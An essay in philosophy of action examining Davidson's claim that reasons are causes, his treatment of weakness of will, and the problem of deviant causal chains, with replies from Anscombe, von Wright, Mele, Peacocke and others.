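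Davidson thinks wants explain more than solubility does. Solubility is defined by a single test, whether the thing dissolves in water, but no single test defines a desire, because desires also appear in feelings and in behaviour that they don't rationalize. Someone who wants to leave a dinner may keep looking at the clock, though that is not a way of leaving. Davidson concedes that the relation between desire and action "is not simply empirical", since nothing would count as a desire if it had no bearing on what anyone did. This is compatible with his causal claim, which requires only two distinct events, and events can be distinct even if our concepts of them are not independent.

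### Causes, laws and the hurricane

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that reasons differ from ordinary causes because ordinary causes involve laws. David Hume had defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. But when we say that a man handed over his wallet because someone threatened him, we don't imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances, still less that everyone would.

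The usual reply was that we do have rough laws about how people respond to threats, and that psychologists could refine them by distinguishing between kinds of threat and kinds of person. Davidson, who had spent years on experiments about choice, calls this reply "delusive". The consideration we later call *the* reason for an act was usually only one of many when the person acted. Predicting what someone will do would require a theory that compares the strengths of his various wants and beliefs, and refining a generalization about a single want cannot produce one.

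So Davidson gives up on laws that connect reasons with actions, and argues that causal claims don't need laws of that kind. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain that it did, without knowing any law from which one could predict which blows break which windows. The generalization that fragile things tend to break when struck hard enough is only evidence that some law covers the case. Refining it wouldn't produce that law, which would be quantitative and use quite different concepts.

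Davidson argues that Hume's claim that causes involve laws is ambiguous. It might mean that "A caused B" entails a particular law that uses the same words we used to describe A and B, or only that there is some law that A and B fall under when suitably described. Davidson accepts the weaker claim. He suggests, roughly, that one event caused another if and only if the two can be described so that the causal statement follows from a true causal law. To keep this analysis from being trivial, he requires that a causal law be confirmed by its instances and support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances.

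Davidson's example is a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* therefore caused the event reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but nobody would look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events. Davidson thinks it is only slightly less ridiculous to look for a law connecting hurricanes with catastrophes, because the laws that would predict the damage precisely would not use either concept. Similarly, a want can cause an act although no law mentions wants or acts. The law that covers the two events may classify them in neurological, chemical or physical terms.

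This answers Hart and Honoré's argument if every cause falls under some law, an assumption Davidson takes from Hume without argument. Anscombe later denied it in her 1971 lecture "Causality and Determination". But if she is right that causes need no laws, the lack of laws about reasons is no obstacle to C2 either.

### Knowing one's own reasons

A person normally knows why she is doing something without collecting evidence, and it may seem that nobody could know a causal connection in this way. Davidson answers partly by denying that people are always right about their reasons. Suppose I believe that I am poisoning Charles to save him pain. I may be wrong that I am poisoning him, because I may have picked up the wrong cup and be drinking the poison myself. I may also be wrong about my reason. I want to save Charles pain, but I also want him out of the way, and that second motive may be the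 one that moved me, even though I would rather think it was the kinder one.

Usually, though, people are right about their reasons without having evidence for them. Davidson grants this but doubts that it shows the knowledge is not causal. To know that one thing caused another, a person needs to know at most that some law covers the case, not which law. Hume admitted that a single instance is often enough to persuade us that such a law exists.

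Speaks rightly objects that this removes a reason for thinking such knowledge impossible without making it any easier to understand. We observe Hume's single instance, whereas a person who knows her own reason has typically observed nothing. Still, the original objection was supposed to show that reasons are not causes, and a gap in our understanding of self-knowledge does not establish that. People also know their own beliefs and pains without evidence, and this too is hard to explain.

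### Actions and mere happenings

Some philosophers were uneasy with the idea that actions have causes. Melden wrote that a person who faces a chain of causes is "a helpless victim of all that occurs in and to him". But he also held that actions are often identical with bodily movements, and that bodily movements have causes. Davidson thinks Melden contradicts himself if he then denies that the causes of the movement also cause the action.

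Davidson suspects that the unease comes from assuming that a cause always needs a causer. If my action has a cause, we then ask who caused it. If I did, my causing it seems to be another action with its own cause, and so on without end. If I did not, I am a victim. Davidson replies that "Some causes have no agents". These include changes in a person's beliefs and wants, and because such changes are reasons as well as causes, the events they bring about are free and intentional actions.

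Ingalla (2026), in *Anomalous Monism as a Theory of Free Action*, turns this last thought into four conditions. Most compatibilists, who hold that an action can be free even though it has causes, think a theory of mind must be able to meet them. The person must be in some state, the state must cause the action, we must be able to attribute a state to the person as a reason for the action, and the cause and the reason must be the same state. Ingalla argues that Davidson's later theory of mind allows for all four. The last condition matters most, because without it a man's reasons could accompany his behaviour while something else in him produced it, and Melden's word "victim" would then be fair.

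### What else could turn "and" into "because"?

Philosophers have offered several non-causal answers to Davidson's challenge, and the poisoner is a good test for them. He wants to save Charles pain, and he also wants Charles out of the way. Each want, together with the belief that the poison will achieve it, is a primary reason by C1. Suppose that only the kinder reason moved him. A non-causal answer must explain what makes that true.

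Anscombe returned to the subject in "The Causation of Action" (1983). According to Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, she argues that a cause must be a distinct thing that we find to have a certain effect, and that whatever makes an action intentional is not distinct in this way, because we can specify it only by describing the intentional action itself. In another late paper, she replied directly to Davidson that even if someone did find a causal connection between the poisoner's want and his act, we could still ask whether he acted for the sake of that end.

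Her own account, on Singh's reconstruction, is that a person's understanding of what he is doing gives the action its structure. If I wave my hand to get your attention, I do it for that purpose because, in waving, I understand myself as getting your attention. My understanding makes the movement part of that activity, as an arrangement makes some stones an arch, but it does not cause my hand to move. Kietzmann uses this account to answer Davidson. On his view, a person acts for the reason that figures in his own knowledge of what he is doing, which he has without observing himself. So the poisoner acts from kindness if what he knows himself to be doing is saving Charles pain.

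This works for people who are honest with themselves, but Davidson chose a case in which the man may be mistaken, and Kietzmann gives another. Adrian gives money to Betty, who is in financial trouble. He sincerely thinks he is helping a friend, but he is really moved by the wish to look generous. If Adrian's reason is the one he understands himself to be acting on, he gave the money to help her. Singh accepts that Anscombe would have to say something like this, since she denied that psychoanalysis could reveal to a man a reason he had all along without knowing it. The causal theorist can say, much more naturally, that both wishes would have justified the gift but only one produced it. Nor does Anscombe's question about the sake of the end refute C2. It shows that causing an act is not enough to be the reason it was done, and Davidson had already said as much in a footnote. What more is needed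 became a serious problem for him in the 1970s.

Other opponents look beyond the agent's own understanding to the rest of his life. In a lecture, Wittgenstein imagined walking by a river with his student James Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Perhaps Taylor subconsciously hated him, or perhaps he was pointing at something. We would accept that he was pointing if a church steeple stood in view, he had never shown any ill will and we knew him to be truthful. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made this into a direct reply to Davidson. He held that a person's reason for acting is the one by which we understand the action, given what the person says about it and what we know of his character. This allows for Adrian's case, because his friends may know him well enough to correct him.

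Queloz separates two questions: how we tell which reason a person acted on, and what makes it the one he acted on. Those who deny that reasons are causes have the stronger case on the first question, since we go by what people say and how they have behaved before, without checking for causes. Kietzmann adds that Davidson's own later account of how we interpret one another gives causes no role. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, likewise objects that calling reasons causes doesn't explain how we find out which reasons people act on. But Davidson was asking the second question, what makes it true that a person acted because of a particular reason. Our evidence for that can differ from what makes it true, just as a detective's evidence about who fired a gun differs from what makes someone the killer.

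Queloz thinks the pattern can answer that question too. He suggests that a reason is the operative one because it outweighs the others from the agent's own point of view. But people who act against their better judgement, the subject of Davidson's 1970 paper, act on reasons that they themselves think are outweighed. The poisoner is difficult for von Wright as well. If he has nursed Charles for years, devotedly but with growing resentment, both motives may fit his history equally well. If the best interpretation settles which motive moved him, and there are two best interpretations, there is no fact about which one did. Von Wright is willing to say something like this. On his view, a man who comes to see his motives differently makes a new connection rather than discovering one that was there all along. Queloz points out that Davidson too would find no fact of the matter if a person's behaviour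 were incoherent enough. But the poisoner's behaviour is coherent, and most people would think that one of his motives could have moved him without the other, whether or not anyone could tell.

Carl Ginet, an American philosopher who defends the possibility of uncaused free action, explains which reason an agent acted for by something in the agent's mind, but doesn't rely on the agent's self-knowledge. According to Capraru's summary of papers that Ginet published from 1989 onwards, an intention that accompanies the action picks out the reason for it. The poisoner wants both to save Charles pain and to get him out of the way. As he pours, he intends by this act to do only the first, though he would be glad of the second. On Ginet's view, this intention need not have caused the pouring.

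This separates the two reasons, and Capraru thinks it meets Davidson's challenge. It depends on intentions being something over and above wants and beliefs, which Davidson denied in 1963. But he came to accept states of intending in 1974, so he could not have rejected Ginet's proposal on that ground afterward. A better objection is that an accompanying intention might have no effect on the act. Suppose the poisoner intends his act to save Charles pain, but this intention and the want behind it make no difference to what his hand does, and his resentment guides every movement. It is hard to believe that he acts out of kindness. But if the intention has to guide the hand, Ginet seems to need a causal connection after all.

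George Wilson (1989) and Scott Sehon, in work from 1994 onwards, treat purpose as basic. On Wilson's analysis, a person does something intentionally if and only if there is something he does it *in order to* do. The poisoner's two reasons differ in that he pours in order to save Charles pain, not in order to be rid of him. The lecture notes *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* observe that Davidson could accept this analysis as incomplete, since he would go on to explain "in order to" by causes, which Wilson and Sehon deny is possible.

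According to Sehon, if an action is directed at a goal, the person would have acted differently in circumstances where that goal required something different. We can therefore tell the poisoner's possible purposes apart by asking what he would have done if a doctor had found a way to end Charles's pain, or if Charles had been about to move abroad for good. If he would have put the cup away in the first case and poured in the second, he was acting to save Charles pain. A causal theorist would ask the same questions, but would say that the answers come out as they do because one want was producing the act. Sehon regards the most basic facts about purpose as irreducible and accepts that they have no deeper explanation. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what we expect from a philosophical account. D'Oro (2011), in *Reasons and causes*, argues that a change in such expectations did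 more for the causal theory than any conclusive argument in its favour.

Capraru concludes that the opponents have met Davidson's challenge as he posed it, and replaces it with another, which is to explain why people often do what they have reason to do. We should expect this if reasons tend to cause the actions they favour, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence. Ginet would have to explain why people's desires so regularly match their actions if the desires have no part in producing those actions. Wilson considered a version of the question and answered that it is simply a fundamental fact about agency that people who have no objective in acting will not even try to act. Capraru thinks this restates what needed explaining.

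The opponents have a better reply, which draws on Davidson's own principle of charity. According to this principle, which Glock discusses, we can make sense of people's beliefs, desires and actions only by treating them as largely rational. If so, a creature whose behaviour never fitted its supposed reasons would not have reasons, and the general match is no coincidence. But this explains only why anything that has reasons must mostly act on them, not why this man, who wanted a drink a moment ago, is now walking to the tap. An ordinary causal explanation does account for that, and I think this is the best argument for holding that reasons, or the states in which people have them, are among the causes of what people do. It does not yet show that causing the action is what makes one reason rather than another the poisoner's own.

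Critics have also used the hurricane against Davidson. In "Mental Events" (1970) he argued that each mental event that causes or results from a physical one is itself a physical event, and that there are no strict laws about events described in mental terms, a position he called anomalous monism. So if a want causes an act, the strict law covering them describes the want in physical terms. The hurricane reported on page 5 caused the damage, but being reported there had nothing to do with the damage. Critics worry that a want's being a want *to save Charles pain* is just as irrelevant to what the poisoner does. Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that causation relates events however we describe them, so it makes no sense to say that an event causes something "as physical" and not "as mental". He added that mental features depend on physical ones, in that two events cannot differ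 mentally without also differing physically. A different want would therefore have been a different physical event, possibly with different effects. This gives Ingalla the single state that is both cause and reason, but it does not show that the state causes the act because of what makes it a reason. Unless that is shown, Davidson has explained why the poisoner's hand moved but not quite why "to save him pain" is the right answer to "Why?"

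## 1970 to 1973: weakness of will and the wrong kind of cause

By 1973 Davidson had found two problems in his account. The first was weakness of will, in which people act on a reason that they themselves think is the weaker one. This ought to be impossible if better reasons are stronger causes, and it led him to give up the view that a person's reasons are related to her action as premises are to a conclusion. The second was that a reason can cause the very movement it is a reason for without the person making that movement intentionally. This led him to give up hope of defining intentional action.

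### Getting out of bed against one's better judgement

A man has just settled into bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He reasons that his teeth are strong and decay slowly at his age, while getting up would spoil his calm and might give him a bad night's sleep. Everything considered, he judges that he would do better to stay in bed. But his feeling that he ought to brush his teeth is too strong for him to resist, and he wearily gets up and does it.

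Davidson tells this story in "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?", partly to free the subject from moral philosophy. We tend to picture a weak-willed person as someone whose pleasures defeat her sense of duty. Here a sense of duty defeats a pleasure that the man thinks he should choose. Davidson calls such acts incontinent, the traditional English word for what Aristotle called *akrasia*. Let *a* be the option the person thinks better and *b* the one she takes. She acts incontinently in doing *b* if and only if:

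- she does *b* intentionally;
- she believes that she could do *a* instead;
- she judges that *a* would be better than *b*, all things considered.

The definition does not require that she ever decided on *a* or intended to do it. Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is instead a failure to stick to one's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Holton has in mind resolutions, which people make to resist inclinations they expect to feel later. Suppose a woman resolves on Monday to run on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she feels lazy, persuades herself that rest would be best and stays on the sofa. Her will is weak in Holton's sense but not in Davidson's, since she is doing what she now thinks best. Holton's definition requires intentions that last from one day to the next, which Davidson's theory did not yet include.

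Davidson thought it "absolutely certain" that incontinent actions occur. But he also found two other principles self-evident, and they seem to rule such actions out:

**P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks she is free to do either, then she will do *a* intentionally if she does either of them intentionally.

**P2.** If someone judges that *a* would be better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

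**P3.** There are incontinent actions.

The man judges that staying in bed would be better, so by P2 he wants to stay in bed more than he wants to get up. By P1, if he does either intentionally, he will stay in bed. Yet he intentionally gets up.

Some philosophers respond by denying P3. R. M. Hare held that to judge sincerely that one ought to do something is to accept a command addressed to oneself, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it if she can. A person who seems to act against her judgement must therefore be unable to do otherwise, like Medea overwhelmed by fury, or must mean by "I ought" only that other people would say so. Aristotle compared the incontinent man's knowledge to that of a drunk muttering verses of Empedocles. Davidson accepts that some cases are like these but denies that all are. He quotes J. L. Austin's description of helping himself to two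 portions of an ice-cream pudding at a college dinner when there was one for each guest. Austin did not snatch the food or wolf it down, and he observed that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

### Why conflicting reasons cannot be premises of a proof

Davidson thinks P1 to P3 seem inconsistent because we misunderstand how people reason about what to do. The mistake already causes trouble in ordinary conflicts of reasons, where nobody's will is weak. Suppose that a lie would save a life. If a reason supports an action as premises support a conclusion, the person can argue in two ways:

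1. Saving a life is better than not saving it. Telling this lie will save a life. So telling it is better than not telling it.
2. Not lying is better than lying. Telling this would be lying. So not telling it is better than telling it.

One option can't be both better and worse than another, so the two conclusions contradict each other. Since a sensible person may accept all the premises and the steps are valid, we must have misstated the premises.

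One could avoid the contradiction by holding that there is only one ultimate principle, or that a higher principle always settles which of the others gives way. Davidson rejects this because he thinks reasons for acting are "irreducibly multiple". One could also weaken both conclusions, so that telling the lie is prima facie better (better at first sight, or in one respect) and so is not telling it. These conclusions are compatible, but they mean only that there is some reason to lie and some reason not to, as there is for almost any action. The cook's syllogism about sage had a conclusion of this weak kind, which may be enough to show what appealed to her about adding sage. But someone deciding whether to lie needs to know which option the reasons favor overall.

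Davidson borrows his solution from Hempel's work on evidence. A falling barometer means it will almost certainly rain, and a red sky at night means it almost certainly won't. If the barometer is falling and the sky is red on the same evening, we seem able to prove both that rain is almost certain and that dry weather is. But "almost certainly" describes how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and the error is to treat it as part of the conclusion. The falling barometer makes rain probable, and the red sky makes dry weather probable. Both statements can be true of the same evening, and neither entails that it will rain or that it won't.

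He treats "prima facie" in the same way, as a relation between an evaluation and its ground. We can write *pf(a is better than b, r)* for "*r* makes *a* prima facie better than *b*". The man in bed then makes these two judgements, which do not conflict:

- *pf(brushing is better than staying in bed, brushing protects my teeth)*
- *pf(staying in bed is better than brushing, getting up will spoil my calm)*

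He also considers everything he thinks relevant, which Davidson labels *e*, and reaches a third:

- *pf(staying in bed is better than brushing, e)*

The third judgement does not follow logically from the other two, because there is no general formula for adding up reasons, just as there is none for combining signs of the weather. It takes more into account, but like them it is a judgement about what certain considerations support. Davidson writes that reasoning which stops at this point is "practical only in its subject, not in its issue". To act, a person needs an unconditional judgement, with no ground mentioned, such as "Brushing is better than staying in bed". Davidson later identified intention with this kind of judgement.

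The three principles are now consistent, because P2 concerns unconditional judgements, while the definition of incontinence concerns what the person judges all things considered. In the light of everything he has considered, the man judges that staying in bed is better. But he also judges unconditionally that brushing is better, so he wants to brush more than he wants to stay in bed, and he brushes.

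### How someone can make both judgements

"All things considered" refers to what the person believes and values, not to everything that is true. If it referred to every truth, then *a* would simply be better whenever it was better all things considered, and the man would be making a logical blunder. But it is still hard to see how he could survey everything he thinks relevant, find that it supports staying in bed, and judge outright that getting up is better.

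The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry compares the gap between these judgements to one in detective work. Hercule Poirot may find that the evidence he has seen points, on balance, to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. The comparison explains why someone might not draw the outright conclusion, but the man in bed draws the opposite one, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Weakness of Will* make clear. His case is as if Poirot had concluded that someone else was guilty.

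Davidson answers by distinguishing what causes a judgement from what the person takes to support it. If a consideration is someone's reason for a judgement, his holding it must be among the judgement's causes, but it may cause a judgement without being his reason for it. He may even think it counts against that judgement. So it is consistent to suppose that a man recognizes that his beliefs and values support staying in bed, and that they also cause him to reject it. Davidson thus keeps the view that reasons are causes while denying that the reason someone thinks best must be the strongest cause.

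The man's failing is irrationality. Carnap and Hempel had pointed out that rational people believe the hypothesis best supported by all the relevant evidence they have, though logic does not require it. Davidson proposes a counterpart for action, the principle of continence: "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". Tenenbaum explains that, for Davidson, violating this principle is what makes the weak-willed person irrational. The man has a reason to brush his teeth, since brushing protects them, but no reason for acting on it instead of on one he thinks is better. Davidson concludes that such a person cannot fully understand himself and finds in his own act "something essentially surd", something that resists reason.

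Davidson returned to this in later essays, which appear in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Marcia Cavell's introduction explains that a belief and desire are ordinarily both the cause of an action and the reason for it, but in the puzzling cases the cause is not a reason. To allow for this, Davidson came to think that a mind contains several partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories. One structure can then affect another without giving it a reason, much as one person can affect another. He had shown in 1970 that an incontinent act can be described without contradiction, but he thought that explaining it required a more elaborate theory of the mind.

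Other philosophers doubt that incontinent acts are always irrational. Nomy Arpaly (2000) describes Emily, who has long thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reviews her decision, she discounts her growing sadness and restlessness. One day she impulsively leaves because of those feelings, still believing that she ought to stay. In fact the work does not suit her talents, and she has excellent reasons to leave. Arpaly treats Emily's best judgement as just one more belief. She thinks Emily acts rationally because leaving fits most of her beliefs and desires.

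Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasoned badly, because she ignored her own conclusion. Both sides can be right, since Arpaly assesses what Emily did and her opponents assess how she came to do it. Davidson needs only the second assessment. His principle is also stronger than he needs, as the encyclopedia entry points out. A principle that forbade intentionally doing something else in place of what one judges best, without requiring one to do the best thing, would be enough to find fault with the man in bed.

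### Acting against an outright judgement

Davidson has explained how someone can act against what she judges best all things considered, but P1 and P2 still imply that nobody intentionally acts against what she judges best outright. Michael Bratman (1979) gives an apparent counterexample. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, though he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink when his reasons for abstaining are so much stronger. Sam answers that he isn't stupid enough to think that. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

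On Davidson's view, Sam can judge abstaining best only in the light of what he has considered, and must judge outright that drinking is better. Nothing in Sam's story suggests this. He isn't waiting for more evidence about the merits of sobriety, as Poirot might wait for more evidence about Mustard. Alfred Mele calls acts like Sam's "strict akratic action", and David Pears called them "last-ditch akrasia". Critics have remarked that Davidson ends up surprisingly close to Hare, since both allow some related cases but rule out the one that seems most familiar. According to the notes to the encyclopedia entry, Davidson never committed himself to the exact wording of P1 and P2, but very likely thought acts like Sam's impossible.

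The obvious response is to give up P2. Mele argues that the strength of a want can differ from the value a person places on what she wants, as when a reward close at hand attracts her more than she thinks it deserves. This allows for Sam's case, but it is risky to deny any link between judgement and motivation. Hare pointed out that nobody is puzzled when a person thinks one stone the roundest on the beach and picks up another. If judging something best had no special connection with doing it, Sam's drinking would be no more puzzling than that. And if the craving overcomes Sam regardless of what he values, we may wonder whether he is drinking freely.

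McDowell (2010), in *What is the content of an intention in action?*, calls Davidson's explanation of weakness of will strained, and thinks the trouble begins when Davidson requires an outright judgement. In an example of Anscombe's, a man takes a dish of pig's tripes because it is full of vitamin X. According to *McDowell on action and intention #2* (2017), McDowell argues that this reason fully explains why the man takes the dish, whether or not he has weighed its disgusting taste. On this view, the man's reasoning ends in his taking the dish, and he need not also reach a verdict in its favour. A weak-willed person judges that other considerations outweigh her reason, yet she treats it as enough to act on. So Sam may judge outright that he ought to abstain and still drink for the comfort the wine gives.

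A defender of Davidson can ask what treating a reason as enough could be, other than judging that it is enough. McDowell answers that it is just acting for that reason. His answer is economical and fits Sam's own report, but it leaves less to say about what goes wrong in Sam. On Davidson's account two of Sam's judgements conflict, while on McDowell's the conflict is between a judgement and an act, and we still have to explain why a person's acts ought to follow her judgements. The 2017 discussion calls the two accounts of weakness a "score draw" and holds that the choice between them must depend instead on how people know what they are doing.

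Others try to keep Davidson's link between acting and judging while allowing for cases like Sam's. Stout, in *Acting Against Your Better Judgement* (2021), argues that the better judgement is unconditional after all. A person makes it from the rational perspective she thinks she ought to have, but she may actually have a different one. Abstaining is desirable from the perspective Sam thinks he ought to have, but drinking is desirable from the one he has tonight. Stout must then explain how the perspective enters into the judgement. If it is part of what Sam judges, his better judgement looks conditional again. If it is only the standpoint from which he judges, he makes two unconditional judgements that contradict each other.

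Chislenko (2016), in *Intention and Normative Belief*, accepts the contradiction. He thinks an intention to do something is a belief that one ought to do it. A weak-willed person therefore believes both that she ought to do something and that she ought not to. She acts on one belief, though she often holds the other more strongly or more reflectively. In *Akratic Action under the Guise of the Good* (2020), he defends this account against the worry that it implies people are systematically wrong about their own beliefs. The worry is serious in Sam's case, because Sam denies that he thinks it best to drink.

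Davidson also allowed that a person can believe each of two contradictory propositions, as long as she keeps them apart and does not believe their conjunction. But he cannot combine this with P2 as it stands. If Sam judged each option better than the other, P2 would imply that he wanted each more than the other, which is impossible if one of the two wants must be stronger.

It therefore seems better to weaken P2 so that, *in so far as she is rational*, a person who judges *a* better than *b* wants *a* more than *b*. This explains why Sam puzzles us and the person picking up stones does not, and it lets us accept that Sam means what he says. Davidson would still need prima facie judgements to describe conflicts of reasons, but no longer to show how weakness of will is possible. However, he could no longer assume that anyone who does something intentionally has judged it better outright, and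 his later theory of intention relies on that assumption.

### Freedom to act, and three attempts at a law

The idea that an attitude can cause something without being the reason for it had helped Davidson with weakness of will, but in "Freedom to Act" (1973) it became a difficulty for him. In that essay he asks whether being free to do something is a causal power, somewhat like solubility. G. E. Moore had suggested that "She could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. One objection is that choosing is itself something people do, so we would still have to explain what it is for her to be free to choose.

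Davidson replaces the choice with beliefs and desires. In his example, a man saws a piano in half because he wants to throw it out of the window and believes that halving it will help. Coming to have that desire and belief is not something the man does, so the question of whether he was free to do it does not arise. Davidson proposes, roughly, that a person can do something intentionally, under a given description, if he would do it given beliefs and desires that rationalize it under that description.

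If this analysis of freedom were correct, it would also provide a definition of intentional action and a law of behaviour, since people with the right beliefs and desires would always act on them. Davidson holds that either all three are correct or none is, and he tests them by examining three recent proposals.

Paul Churchland proposed as a law that a person will do an act if she wants a result, thinks the act is the best way to get it, knows how to do the act, is able to do it and has no overriding want. Davidson objects that we seem to have no way of telling that a want is overriding except by seeing that the person acts on it. A simpler problem is that she may want the result and believe that the act would produce it without ever putting the two together. People do not draw every conclusion their beliefs entail, and there is no more reason to think they act on every reason they have.

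Alvin Goldman restricted his law to basic acts, such as raising a hand, which a person performs whenever she wants to and nothing external prevents her. Davidson replies that she wants to perform an act of a certain kind, but her want can cause only a particular event. She may want to raise her hand, know that she can, and not raise it. Worse, her want may cause her hand to go up in such a way that she doesn't raise it intentionally.

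David Armstrong came closest to seeing this difficulty. He asked what we must add to "He tried to do it" to get "He did it intentionally". An example of Daniel Bennett's shows that it isn't enough for the trying to bring about the result. A man shoots at his victim and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample and kill the victim. The man wanted his victim dead, and his attempt caused the death, yet it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. Armstrong's remedy is to require that events follow, at least roughly, the course of the man's reasoning. The man reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, that the bullet would enter the victim's body, and that the wound would kill him, but the stampede killed him instead.

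### The climber

Davidson was unsure whether Armstrong's condition solves the problem of the pigs, but he thought another problem "insurmountable". A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do so intentionally.

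The climber meets both of the 1963 conditions. He has a pro attitude towards ridding himself of the weight and believes that loosening his hold would do it, so he has the primary reason that C1 requires. That reason causes the loosening, which satisfies C2. C1 and C2 together are therefore not enough for intentional action.

Armstrong's condition does not exclude the climber either. If he had reasoned about what to do, he would have started from the thought that loosening his hold would drop the other man, and everything after the loosening happens as he would have expected. In the case of the pigs, the causal chain goes wrong outside the agent, after he has intentionally pulled the trigger, whereas here it goes wrong inside the climber, between his attitudes and his hands. His reasoning would not have included that stretch. Davidson adds that it doesn't help to require that the climber also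 want to loosen his hold, because we would still have to say how the first want and the belief caused this one, and how this one caused the loosening.

Davidson came to "despair of spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalize it. In a footnote to the 1963 paper, he had looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he now gave up that hope. On the account that remained, a person acts with a certain intention if attitudes and beliefs that rationalize the act cause it in the right way. He left "the right way" undefined, and in "Intending" he called the account "incomplete and unsatisfactory". He still held that reasons are causes and that freedom to act is a causal power, though one that nobody can define without using the notion of intention.

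He also had a general reason for expecting the search to fail. If we could list every condition that must hold for a person to act, we would no longer need the word "cause", because we could say that whenever those conditions hold, people act. "Unavoidable mention of causality is a cloak for ignorance," he wrote. But a precise law of this kind would have to describe its conditions in physical or at least behavioural terms, and, as Davidson had argued in "Mental Events", no strict laws connect such descriptions with mental ones. This is a good argument against a law that would predict what people do, but a weaker one against a definition, which may use the word "cause" as long as it specifies the kind of causing. Later causal theorists have mostly tried to specify it.

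### Three repairs

The climber never chose to let go, so we might require that his reasons cause an intention and that the intention cause the movement. This requirement excludes him but not a second climber, who decides to let go and is so appalled by his decision that his hands go slack before he begins to carry it out. In *Springs of Action* (1992), Mele responds by distinguishing intentions for later from intentions to act now, and by holding that an intention to act now directly sets off the bodily process. If the second climber meant to let go after counting to ten, his hands slackened too early for him to be carrying out his intention. If he meant to let go at once, a fit of nerves came between the intention and the slackening, so the intention did not set it off directly. Mele's account correctly implies that he did not let go intentionally in either case.

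George Wilson objected that nervousness can be part of an intentional action. A weightlifter's intention to lift an enormous weight may agitate him, and the agitation may enable him to lift it. Mele can answer that the intention still directs the lift and the agitation only adds force. That seems true, but then what matters is that the intention directs the movement, not that it causes it directly, and we need to know what it is for an intention to direct a movement.

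Christopher Peacocke answers in *Holistic Explanation* (1979) that the movement must depend systematically on the content of the intention. To test this on the second climber, suppose he had intended to open only his left hand, or to let the rope out slowly. His horror would still have made both hands go slack. The movement of his hands depends on how frightened he is, so he fails the test. A climber who lets go intentionally passes it, because his hands would have moved differently if he had intended something different. The weightlifter passes too. If he had meant to lift the bar only to his chest, he would have stopped there, however agitated he was.

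Peacocke saw that this was not quite enough. A neurophysiologist might read a man's intentions from his brain and stimulate his nerves so that his body does exactly what he intends. The man's movements would then depend on his intentions in the required way, but Peacocke thought the man would not be acting. Peacocke therefore excluded causal chains that run through another person's intentions.

John Bishop argued in *Natural Agency* (1989) that this excludes too much, since someone can help a disabled person act without taking over the action. He asked instead who controls the movement by receiving feedback on it and making corrections. Suppose a second person relays signals from the climber's brain to his hands. If she watches the hands and adjusts the signal whenever they go astray, she is in control. If she only passes the signals on, and the climber notices and corrects any errors, he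 is in control and can let go intentionally with her help.

In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Setiya makes a related appeal to guidance, arguing that what moves a person to act must also keep guiding her behaviour towards its object. Harry Frankfurt had made guidance central in 1978, though as an objection to causal theories, which are concerned only with what happened before the movement. The nervous climber's want starts his hands opening but does not guide them after that. If the rope caught on his glove, he would not be ready to shake it free, whereas someone letting go intentionally would open his fingers further until the rope ran out. A person can guide a movement without having to correct it. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is guiding the car even if he makes no adjustment, because he is ready to step in.

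These conditions give the right answer about Davidson's climber and explain much of what "the right way" involves. Whether they amount to a definition depends on how we explain guidance. If guidance is the person's intentional control of her movement, the account is circular. If it is any process that detects and corrects errors, it includes the reflexes that keep a standing person balanced, which nobody would call intentional. A causal theorist can add that the process must work from the person's intention, but she then has to explain what that means, which was the original question. Less is left unexplained than in 1973, but nobody has clearly given a definition that avoids circularity.

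### Sceptics about the right kind of cause

Anscombe expected attempts to specify the right causal connection to fail. In the late paper in which she answered Davidson directly, she remarked that he could only postulate such a connection "in the happy security that none such can be found". Wilson concluded from the failures that causes could not explain what was missing. On his view, the climber's movement lacks a purpose. The climber did not loosen his hold *in order to* be rid of the weight, and no list of causes would supply that purpose.

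Douglas Lavin gives a deeper diagnosis in "Must There Be Basic Action?" (2013). Causal theorists generally think that a person's reasoning about means ends in some basic action, such as opening her hand, and that what follows is just a process that her mental states start. The climber's nerves intervene at that point. Lavin doubts that there is such a point. He thinks that even a simple action has parts that the person does for the sake of the whole, so her understanding of what she is doing extends to every part of it. If so, we cannot analyze an action as a movement plus a separate mental cause, and we should expect attempts to do so to run into examples like the climber.

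This would be a strong objection to a definition of action in terms of causes, but it is a weaker objection to the more modest position Davidson retreated to. Philosophers have run into the same problem about perception and memory. A person remembers an event only if it caused her present impression of it, but she doesn't remember it if it caused the impression only by leading someone to tell her about it after she had forgotten it. Few philosophers conclude from this that memory does not involve causes. We can similarly hold that no one acts for a reason unless the reason helps to cause the act, even if we can't say in other terms what more is needed.

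The retreat does weaken Davidson's argument against his opponents. Causation was supposed to explain the "because" that they left unexplained. After 1973 he held that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", and he admitted that he could not say what the right way was. This makes Wilson's unanalysed "in order to" harder to dismiss. Davidson still has the advantage that he can say why the climber's want made a difference to what his hands did.

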